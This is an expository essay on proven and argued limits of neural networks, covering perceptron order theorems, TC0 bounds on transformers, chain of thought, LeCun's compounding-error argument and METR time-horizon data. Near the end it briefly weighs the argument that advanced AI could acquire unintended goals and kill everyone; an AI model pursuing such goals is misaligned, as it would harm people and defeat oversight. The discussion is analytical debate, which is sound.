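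The simplest task without one is "exclusive or", or XOR, in which a unit with two inputs must fire if exactly one of them is on. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, and let the unit fire when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $\theta$ is the threshold. The four possible inputs impose four requirements:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0) \text{ must not fire:} &\quad 0 \le \theta \\
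(1,0) \text{ must fire:} &\quad w_1 > \theta \\
(0,1) \text{ must fire:} &\quad w_2 > \theta \\
(1,1) \text{ must not fire:} &\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the second and third lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. By the first line, $\theta$ is not negative, so $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, and therefore $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the fourth line, so no weights work and training cannot find any.

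Adding one unit lets the network compute XOR. The new unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. If the two direct connections have weights of 1 and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, so it fires only when exactly one input is on. Researchers knew this years before the book that made the limits famous. Olazaran cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins, who used XOR to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks. Hawkins wrote that networks with more layers could compute any function, but that nobody had a general method for training the extra layers.

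### Order, parity and connectedness

XOR is a toy example. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what happens to perceptrons as pictures get larger. Both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a centre of the rival symbolic approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. They let each intermediate unit of a perceptron compute anything from the points it was connected to, but limited the number of those points. Without some limit there would be no theory, because a single unit could take in the whole picture and compute the answer itself.

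The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its intermediate units depends on. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. Some tasks keep a low order however large the picture gets. For example, a figure is convex unless a white point lies on the line between two black points, so units that each check three points are enough.

Parity, the task of telling whether the number of black points is odd, is the worst case. Its order equals the number of points in the picture, so at least one unit must depend on all of them. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, goes through the proof, which turns a question about networks into one about polynomials.

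Suppose a perceptron of order $k$ computes parity on $n$ points. Whatever a unit computes from $k$ points, one can rewrite it as a weighted sum of simple checks, each of which tests whether some set of at most $k$ points is entirely black. XOR, for instance, equals $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and the product is 1 only if both points are black. Parity doesn't change when points swap places, so one can average the weights over every possible rearrangement and still have a perceptron that computes parity. After the averaging, all checks on sets of the same size $i$ have the same weight $b_i$. A picture with $t$ black points passes $\binom{t}{i}$ of those checks, because that is the number of ways to choose $i$ points from $t$. The total evidence is therefore

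$$f(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} b_i \binom{t}{i},$$

which is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$. To get parity right, $f$ has to be below the threshold at $t = 0$, above it at $t = 1$, below it again at $t = 2$, and so on up to $n$. That takes $n$ crossings, and a polynomial of degree $k$ can cross a level at most $k$ times. So $k$ must be at least $n$. With $n = 2$ this is XOR again: for a perceptron of order 1, $f$ is a straight line, and a straight line can't go up and then come down.

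Connectedness is the task of telling whether all the black points form a single piece. Its order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. The proof uses a strip with $2m + 1$ rows of $4m^2$ points, with every odd row coloured black. The figure is in one piece only if each of the $m$ rows in between contains at least one black point, which connects the rows on either side. Minsky and Papert proved separately that checking whether each of $m$ such rows contains a black point requires an order of at least $m$, so connectedness does too.

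The growth matters in principle, but the bound is low. With $m = 10$, the strip has 8,400 points, and the bound only requires some unit to depend on at least ten of them. The units in Rosenblatt's machine could take signals from 40. The true requirement may be much higher than the bound. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, Minsky and Papert put it at many hundreds of points for a 100-by-100 picture whose opposite edges are joined.

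Their proof is simpler for perceptrons whose units each take signals only from within a small circle. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a different change at the right end, but both changes together would leave the figure in two pieces. No unit takes signals from both ends, so the evidence from the two changes adds up. If each change alone adds enough evidence to pass the threshold, both together add even more, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. The four versions of the figure correspond to the four inputs of XOR.

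Both tasks are easy for an ordinary computer. To test connectedness, a program can start from one black point, mark every black point it can reach and then check whether any are left over. Minsky and Papert designed a simple robot that can also test connectedness, by moving around the picture while storing only two positions. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people can't see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd, or which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to imitate human perception, so Block did not count the perceptron's failures on these tasks against him. This was a reasonable objection to the choice of tasks, but a person can still get both answers by counting the dots or following a line with a finger, and a perceptron could not work step by step.

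### The judgement about more layers

A network with a second layer can compute parity if its units may depend on the whole picture. The first of $n$ units fires when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their connections to the output have alternating weights of +1 and −1. If $t$ points are black, the first $t$ units fire, and the total is 1 when $t$ is odd and 0 when it is even. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the units have order $n$. Minsky and Papert knew of such machines and listed them as Gamba perceptrons.

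The book discusses machines with several trainable layers only in a short passage near the end, which contains no theorem. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these machines. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might still discover a powerful convergence theorem, a guarantee like Rosenblatt's that training will succeed.

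The judgement turned out to be wrong. In the mid-1980s researchers showed that they could train the extra layers with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book that did most to revive neural networks, reported a small network that learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, thought that people could see this result either as a success or as a sign of how slowly such networks learn. Laboratories now use backpropagation to train transformers.

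### What the book did to research

The dates that Olazaran collected don't fit well with the popular story that *Perceptrons* stopped neural network research for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged that story in 1981, when he told an interviewer that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared up to 1969 "but our book put a stop to those". By about 1966, three years before the book came out, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had largely moved on to other work after failing for years to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Its training rule for a single unit later became a standard way to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Also around 1966, a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network and went on to build Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic methods.

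Rosenblatt continued his work with little money. Marvin Denicoff, who helped fund AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. Military agencies were also becoming less willing to fund basic research. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 limited funding to research with direct military relevance, and a university colleague blamed it for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

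Some groups left three years before the book appeared, so it can't have driven them away. Its arguments may have contributed to their leaving, since Minsky had published similar criticisms in 1961 and many of the book's other arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Olazaran describes the book as the "last push" in a process that was well under way. He works from a sociological theory that technical superiority never explains who wins a scientific controversy, which affects how he reads the episode, but the dates and the funding decisions don't depend on that theory.

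After 1969 many researchers took the theorems as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. Few of them may have read the book. Liu quotes Minsky joking in 1994 that it was "often cited but never read". Papert wrote that more than half of it described surprising things that perceptrons can do. In his account, he and Minsky had asked what such networks are good for, but AI researchers wanted to know whether they were good. Readers were right, though, that the book's tone was negative. Papert admitted to "some hostility" in the work, and wrote that he and Minsky were partly driven by seeing money and effort wasted on practical uses of neural networks.

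Minsky never accepted that later networks had escaped the limits proved for perceptrons. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, he called the escape a "false rumor" and said the original problem was "still there". He argued that a machine that only passes signals from one layer to the next can't learn to count the objects in a picture, and that counting needs internal loops. He was right that no training method can overturn the theorems. But the theorems never covered networks with hidden units of unlimited order, and a large enough layered network can represent the answer for pictures of any fixed size. Later work gives more support to his remark about loops, because theorists have since found a limit of roughly that kind on transformers.

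### Why a transformer that answers at once is limited

A transformer with 28 layers applies the same 28 layers to an input of ten words or ten thousand, so the number of operations it can perform in sequence before producing a word does not grow with the input. Complexity theorists had already studied circuits with this property, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what their results imply.

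The important class is TC0, which contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under two restrictions. The circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same for inputs of every length, and the number of gates must grow no faster than a polynomial in that length. A gate may have any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuit can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is in effect a perceptron's output unit with equal weights. A TC0 circuit therefore works like a very large committee that votes in a fixed number of rounds, with everyone in a round voting at once.

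A transformer that answers at once fits this description, provided that its numbers aren't too precise. Researchers usually assume that the number of bits in each number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, which means something like 20 bits for an input of a million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model handles as units). In each layer, attention computes weighted averages over the tokens. Averaging many numbers is a kind of counting, so a few levels of majority gates can do it. The rest of the layer treats each position separately and is also shallow. A block of gates of fixed depth can therefore replace each layer, and a stack of 28 such blocks also has a fixed depth.

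Parity is in TC0, because the construction with alternating weights needs only two layers of threshold units, so a transformer can represent the perceptron's worst task. The tasks that seem out of reach belong to the class NC1, which allows a circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length but restricts each gate to two inputs. NC1 includes everything in TC0. Most theorists believe it also includes more, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved even that TC0 is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems.

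Extra depth helps, for example, in working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of shuffles. Any two consecutive shuffles amount to a single shuffle, so a circuit can combine the list in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for about a million. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no method can track the cups in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length, so no transformer that answers at once can either. The same holds for working out whether a logical formula of any length, such as "(true and false) or not false", is true. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) uses both tasks as test cases.

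The theorem is about handling lists of every length, so it doesn't imply that a particular model must fail on any list that a person would give it. If each layer of a 28-layer transformer performed one round of pairing, the network could handle $2^{28}$ shuffles, or about 268 million.

### How chain of thought removes the limit

When a transformer writes a chain of thought, each token becomes part of its input for the next one. To follow the cups, it can write down their arrangement after every shuffle, so each step requires only the latest arrangement and the next shuffle. This is the kind of loop that Minsky said layered networks lacked, although it runs through the text rather than inside the network. Kolaitis and Sengupta report how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of intermediate tokens it may write.

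| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to $n$ | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

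Some of these results, including the exact match with polynomial time, assume a simplified form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest.

Theorists prove the lower rows by showing how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape one cell at a time. The transformer uses its chain of thought to record the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves at each step. To find out what the current cell contains, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, finds the most recent step at that position, and reads the symbol written then. A computation with polynomially many steps needs polynomially many tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can calculate each token in polynomial time, so a transformer limited to polynomially many tokens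 can't solve any problem that requires more than polynomial time.

The TC0 limit was proved for transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps, so it does not support a critic's case against today's reasoning models, which do write them out. The theorem helps explain why laboratories gain so much from letting models write out their reasoning, though that explanation should also be treated with caution.

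### A theorem and a benchmark

In 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit on transformers that doesn't depend on TC0 being different from NC1. It concerns a chain of calculations in which each needs the result of the one before. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, works out where the theorem begins to apply to real models. A transformer with $L$ layers can't complete a chain of $L$ such calculations in one go if

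$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. The left side measures how much information a layer can pass on. It multiplies the number $H$ of attention calculations that run side by side, the size $d$ of each one's output and the number $p$ of bits per number. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers, this comes to 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Solving the inequality for $n$ shows that the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of at least $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody will ever write such a prompt.

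Chain of thought still makes a great difference on short prompts. Kurtulush gave three small open models the same questions twice, once with room to reason and once with a tight limit on output length. The limit was 32 or 64 tokens on four of the tests, which left space for little more than an answer, and 256 on a programming test, where the answer is itself code. On a test of school word problems, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.1% with the limit and 91.1% with room to reason. Across the three models and two maths tests, the gain was between 54 and 68 percentage points. On two multiple-choice tests that depend more on knowledge, it was never more than 4.6 points. On the programming test, one model gained 23 points and another lost 29.

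The pattern suggests that the models run out of serial steps when they have to answer at once. However, the theorem can't explain this, because it doesn't apply at these lengths. Strictly speaking, complexity classes can't explain it either, because they describe how difficulty grows as problems get longer without limit, and these word problems take only two to eight steps. Kurtulush matched the tests to classes by rough judgement and asked another language model to check the underlying labels question by question. The agreement between them was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and the target was 0.7. A network with 28 layers can represent a few sums in a row, so the difficulty may be that training doesn't find a way to do them.

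### What training can find

The results on chain of thought show that suitable weights exist, but not whether a model could learn them from examples. A model that has learned a general procedure, such as tracking cups, should be able to follow it on inputs longer than any it saw in training. Researchers call this length generalization, but in experiments transformers often lose accuracy quickly as the chains get longer.

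Kraus and colleagues proved a limit on how an idealised learner generalises from shorter chains of thought to longer ones. The learner is given correct chains of thought up to a certain length and picks a simple transformer that reproduces them all. "Simple" here favours rules that depend on nearby positions and work the same way throughout the text. The learner succeeds if, once the training examples are long enough, the transformer it picks also works on longer ones. Earlier research had shown that the learner succeeds on any task expressible in C-RASP, a small formal language built around counting how often things have occurred so far. Kraus and colleagues proved that C-RASP programs can solve only problems in TC0, even if they write a chain of thought. For a problem outside TC0, the learner must keep failing on some longer inputs, however long its training examples become.

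Chain of thought thus loses its theoretical advantage when the model has to learn a procedure that works at greater lengths. The result mainly requires that the model have a fixed, finite set of tokens and use one of the standard methods for marking each token's position in the text.

Imitating a Turing machine is difficult because it requires copying arbitrary text and finding the most recent of several entries about the same cell, and counting isn't enough for either. Kraus and colleagues avoid both operations by changing the format. They give every cell of the tape its own label, called a signpost token, and let the number of labels grow with the problem. The chain of thought records only changes, giving the old and new values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the record shows three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The cell must now contain 1, and the model can compute this by counting,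 without finding the latest entry.

With these two changes, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. Its chain of thought grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the length of the input. Changing the other condition also works. Kraus and colleagues credit Jiang and others with an earlier proof that did this with a new method of marking positions. Nobody has yet used that method to train a language model.

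They also tested the idea on real networks with 25 million weights, training them on problems up to length 30 and testing them up to length 60. On parity, networks with an ordinary chain of thought failed on longer inputs, while those that recorded changes kept working at twice the training length. On shuffles of five objects, networks that used only signposts succeeded up to about 1.7 times the training length, and those that also recorded changes did better still. These figures come from the best three training runs for each format, so they are a better guide to what training can achieve than to what it usually achieves. Three ready-made language models, with up to 70 billion weights, also generally did better on longer problems when the examples in their prompts used numbers as signposts.

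The conditions of the negative result may not hold for a commercial model. Its training differs from that of the idealised learner, and it has a maximum input length, so it doesn't need an infinite supply of labels. Kraus and colleagues calculate that half as many labels as the maximum number of tokens would be enough.

### Assumptions that builders can change

Each of these proofs depends on an assumption that an engineer can find and remove. The parity theorem assumes that no unit depends on the whole image, the TC0 limit assumes that the model answers without intermediate steps, and the limit on learning assumes a fixed set of tokens. Signposts are the clearest example of a fix that came directly from a negative result, because Kraus and colleagues designed them to address the operations that their theory had identified as obstacles. Engineers had found by trial and error some years earlier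 that similar labels help, and the theory explains why.

The judgement that more layers would be "sterile" was much less useful to builders. It did identify one missing thing, a convergence theorem, which neural network researchers of the 1960s also wanted. In 1962 Widrow published a procedure for training two layers that he had "found by experiment to work well", but it had no guarantee like the one for a single layer, and his group eventually gave up. Both the critics and the discouraged researchers assumed that a training method needs such a guarantee to be useful, but nobody tested this assumption because nobody stated it. Backpropagation has no general guarantee that it will find the right weights, yet it trains nearly every large network today.

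## Arguments from calculation and the case of compounding errors

A critic who has no theorem can still offer a calculation, usually by putting a number that describes a system into a formula and showing that the result is hopeless. The best-known example in AI is LeCun's argument that small errors must ruin any long text that a language model writes one token at a time. Researchers call such models autoregressive because each new token depends on the tokens before it. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, repeated the argument in a seminar at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he wrote on his slides that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

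### The formula and its premises

The argument has three premises, which Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates from the algebra:

- Every token has the same probability $e$ of being an error that takes the answer outside the set of correct ones.
- Errors are independent, so a mistake at one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.
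- The model never recovers from an error.

An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct only if the model avoids an error $n$ times in a row:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

| Length in tokens | $e$ = 1% | $e$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

At an error rate of $e$ per token, the chance of a correct answer halves every $\ln 2 / (-\ln(1-e))$ tokens, or roughly $0.69/e$. This half-life is about 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 693 tokens, still only a page or so of text, at 0.1%.

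The algebra is correct, and LeCun's slide stated that it assumes independent errors. But if all the premises held, every extra token would lower the chance of a correct answer, so a chain of thought would make answers worse. In Kurtulush's experiment, chains of thought greatly improved the models' scores on maths problems. By the same formula, a person who makes one mistake in every hundred words would have almost no chance of producing a correct thousand-word letter, but people reread what they write and fix it.

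### Adding a chance of recovery

In a 2024 interview, LeCun called independence a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) tested this in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* by giving a small open model, Llama 3, the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". In some runs the model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead, but in others it carried on with the false statement. The formula should therefore include the chance of recovery, which is neither zero nor one.

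Suppose that a text is either on track or off track at each step. If it is on track, it goes off with probability $e$. If it is off track, it gets back on with probability $r$. Let $a_t$ be the probability that it is on track after $t$ steps. It can be on track after the next step either because it was on track and stayed there or because it was off track and recovered:

$$a_{t+1} = (1-e)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t).$$

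In the long run $a_t$ settles at a value $a$ that a further step leaves unchanged. Putting $a$ on both sides and cancelling gives $ea = r(1-a)$, which means that texts go off track as often as they come back. Therefore

$$a = \frac{r}{r+e}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, the long-run chance of being on track is 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95%. On average, the text stays on track for 100 steps and then takes five to recover. With $r = 0$, the model reduces to LeCun's formula, which gives a chance of about 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

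The 95% is the chance that the text is on track at step 1,000, even if it went off track earlier. The 0.004% is the chance that it never went off track, and adding recovery to the model doesn't change that. A typical run of 1,000 steps would contain nine or ten errors.

The 95% is the relevant figure when only the final result counts, as with an answer at the end of a chain of thought or a program that has to pass its tests. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, but nobody had to get every line right the first time, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the author can replace it. The 0.004% applies when an error causes immediate harm, such as a payment to the wrong account or the deletion of a file with no backup. It also applies when a model cannot correct its output, as when it must write out the digits of a long sum and nothing else.

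Some formal treatments still leave recovery out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) judges a text by its distance from a reference text of the same length, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces that distance. By that measure, a model that writes a wrong sum, notices and writes the right one gets no credit for the correction. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) holds that a model can't roll back an early error by itself. This is true in that the model can't delete a token, but it can write a correction and rely on that instead. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) allows for a limited chance of recovering from a wrong state, so its analysis is closer to the two-state model.

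### Measuring errors over long tasks

Experiments can test whether the error rate stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

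All but the two smallest of the seven open models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but the near-perfect start doesn't fit a rate that high, so the error rate was rising as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include wrong answers at a chosen rate. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it had some, so the length of the text did not cause their decline. A plausible explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the same manner, so a text full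 of errors makes further errors more likely.

By contrast, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped models without this training, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

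Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model got past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If LeCun's premises held, GPT-5 would have had to make only about one error in 9,750 additions. This task is easier than most long work, because a model can add parts of the list separately and combine the results. A model that can keep a running total may also still fail at a real project, where it must choose among many possible actions.

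LeCun's formula also has a more hopeful reading, which gives the paper its title. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the longest task it can finish with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99% it can be 6,931. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would be a gain of only 0.09 percentage points, which a critic might take as a sign that progress had stopped. By the same calculation, long tasks that look hopeless at a fixed error rate become feasible if the rate keeps falling.

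Another group tested the independence premise directly, and the result was bad for LeCun's formula and also bad for the models. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five leading models repetitive tasks without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. An output counted as correct only if all of it was right. Accuracy stayed close to 100% for short strings and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344 depending on the model and the task. The steady decline that independent errors would cause failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Hou and colleagues described the results with

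$$P(\text{correct}) = \exp(-\beta_0\, n\, \alpha^{\,n-1}),$$

where $\beta_0$ is the error rate on the shortest task and $\alpha$ measures how fast the rate grows with length. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is LeCun's formula in another notation. They found values between 1.003 and 1.10. At $\alpha = 1.02$, the error rate per letter is already more than 50 times as high for a string of 200 letters as for a single letter. Three other curves fitted about as well, so the data show that errors speed up but don't reveal the mechanism. They do show that refuting the independence premise is not enough to rescue the models, since errors that depend on one another can add up faster than independent ones.

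### When recovery fails

The recovery rate needs as much scrutiny as the error rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits recovery into noticing that there is an error, locating it and producing a correct replacement. Without outside help, weaker models in its tests, such as GPT-3.5, corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model, DeepSeek. The paper proposes that stronger models avoid the shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. In the two-state model, this would cancel some of the benefit of a lower error rate, and if $e$ and $r$ both fell by half, $r/(r+e)$ would not change.

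Cutting a task into separate steps can stop errors from spreading, because the model never sees its old mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces along a row. It takes 143 moves with 11 pieces per block. They put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked for each move in a separate call that contained only the current position. This generally improved reliability, but the model could no longer recover from a mistake, because it can't tell from the current position alone that an earlier move was wrong.

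Errors were not spread evenly over the moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most of them, but with 12 or more pieces it got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. Asking several times and taking a majority vote is a good remedy for occasional slips. If a model errs 10% of the time at random, the majority of three votes is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if it errs 60% of the time on a hard move, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. (In the better-known Tower of Hanoi puzzle the error rates were uniformly low, so voting worked.)

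Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the model back a little context. When the votes disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and chose its move by a vote over these plans. With 12 pieces, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 0% of attempts with separate calls alone, 16% with simple voting and 56% with lookahead. It also solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 13 pieces. Different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests that the difficulty of a move depended on the model rather than the puzzle.

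### How long a task agents can finish

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it gets feedback that the models in these experiments did not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an agent would complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about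 a working week, and the length of task that models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

This growth refutes the idea that compounding errors set a fixed limit a few pages into a text. It doesn't show that errors have stopped compounding, since a horizon can double because the error rate halves, because agents recover more often, or both.

METR's data also contain evidence against a uniform error rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times. Most of the failures therefore came from particular tasks that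 GPT-5 couldn't do, not from random errors that were equally likely on any task. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. If the chance of error per minute were constant, the longer tasks would be much harder.

The horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Most tasks in METR's original collection have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own use, its staff judged none of the designs good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, models completed tasks that took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI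 and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

### What is left of LeCun's argument

LeCun's case is much stronger without the claims that errors are independent and permanent. It then requires only that some errors are not noticed in time or cannot be undone. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps and one in a hundred of those errors is fatal in this sense. Recovering from the other errors slows the exponential decline but does not stop it. The chance of avoiding a fatal error is 90.5% over 1,000 steps, 36.8% over 10,000 and 0.005% over 100,000.

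The fatal rate might even rise as a task goes on. A model trained mainly on human text has seen few examples of its own odd mistakes, so after making one it has to continue from a situation unlike those in its training. The planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment had the effect we would expect if this were so. *Planning with Transformers* adds that irrelevant material builds up in the model's input. In its analysis, the chance of picking the wrong one of two candidate tokens approaches one half as that material grows. High reliability is also much harder to reach than an even chance of success. Under a constant error rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 35 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

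This version supports a warning about long tasks that nobody checks, especially where mistakes are costly. It doesn't support the conclusion that the approach is "doomed", because the formula doesn't explain why the error rate should stop falling or why engineers can't add checks. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on its own outputs, including its mistakes. LeCun might reply that reasoning models and agents with checkers are the "major redesign" he allowed for. But then his claim is about a type of system that the leading laboratories have already moved beyond, and it gives them no reason to abandon what they are building now. The formula also doesn't favour the world models he proposes instead. As Sawtell-Rickson points out, an imperfect world model that predicts one state after another will also drift away from reality.

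### Counting arguments

Other skeptics calculate that only a tiny fraction of all possible outcomes would work, and conclude that no one could ever find one of them. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares this to a creationist argument against evolution, which puts the odds against some biological structure at figures like $10^{77}$ to one. Those are the odds against success in a single blind draw, but natural selection keeps the changes that work and builds on them. Working designs also resemble one another. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the eye are about 96% similar.

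A lock with 100 dials of ten digits has $10^{100}$ settings, so nobody could open it by guessing. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, anyone can open it in at most 1,000 tries. Training a neural network is more like opening the lock that clicks, because backpropagation calculates which way to adjust every weight to reduce the error. The number of possible settings is therefore a poor guide to how long the search will take. A good cipher gives no such feedback. A guess that gets 127 of the 128 bits of a key right is no more useful than any other wrong guess, so counting the keys is a sensible way to judge how safe the cipher is from guessing. The strength of a counting argument against an AI method depends on the evidence that training gets no useful feedback along the way.

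Gyges also criticizes van Rooij and colleagues, because they estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations. The criticism applies to that estimate but not to the Ingenia theorem, which relies on a reduction and fails for the reason Guerzhoy found.

The essay's main target is the argument, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that advanced AI built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. The argument rests partly on the claim that the space of possible minds is enormous, and that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges answers that developers don't pick minds at random, because they train on human data and make each system by changing an earlier one. Some defenders reply that the size of the space was only meant to show that dangerous minds are possible,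 which Gyges regards as a weaker claim than the one they wrote. He is right that the number of possible minds can't establish near-certain disaster. But it would be equally wrong to infer that training will produce good goals, since a search guided by feedback can still produce goals nobody intended. Either conclusion needs evidence about what training does.

### When a calculation is good evidence

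The two-state model is no better than LeCun's formula until somebody measures $e$ and $r$. Miranda proposes pairing a language model with a strict checker such as Lean, plotting the success rate against the length of the output, and seeing which formula fits better. He leaves this as an open question and reports no results. If the two-state model fit better, he writes, the compounding argument would still be correct as algebra but wrong about the systems people use.

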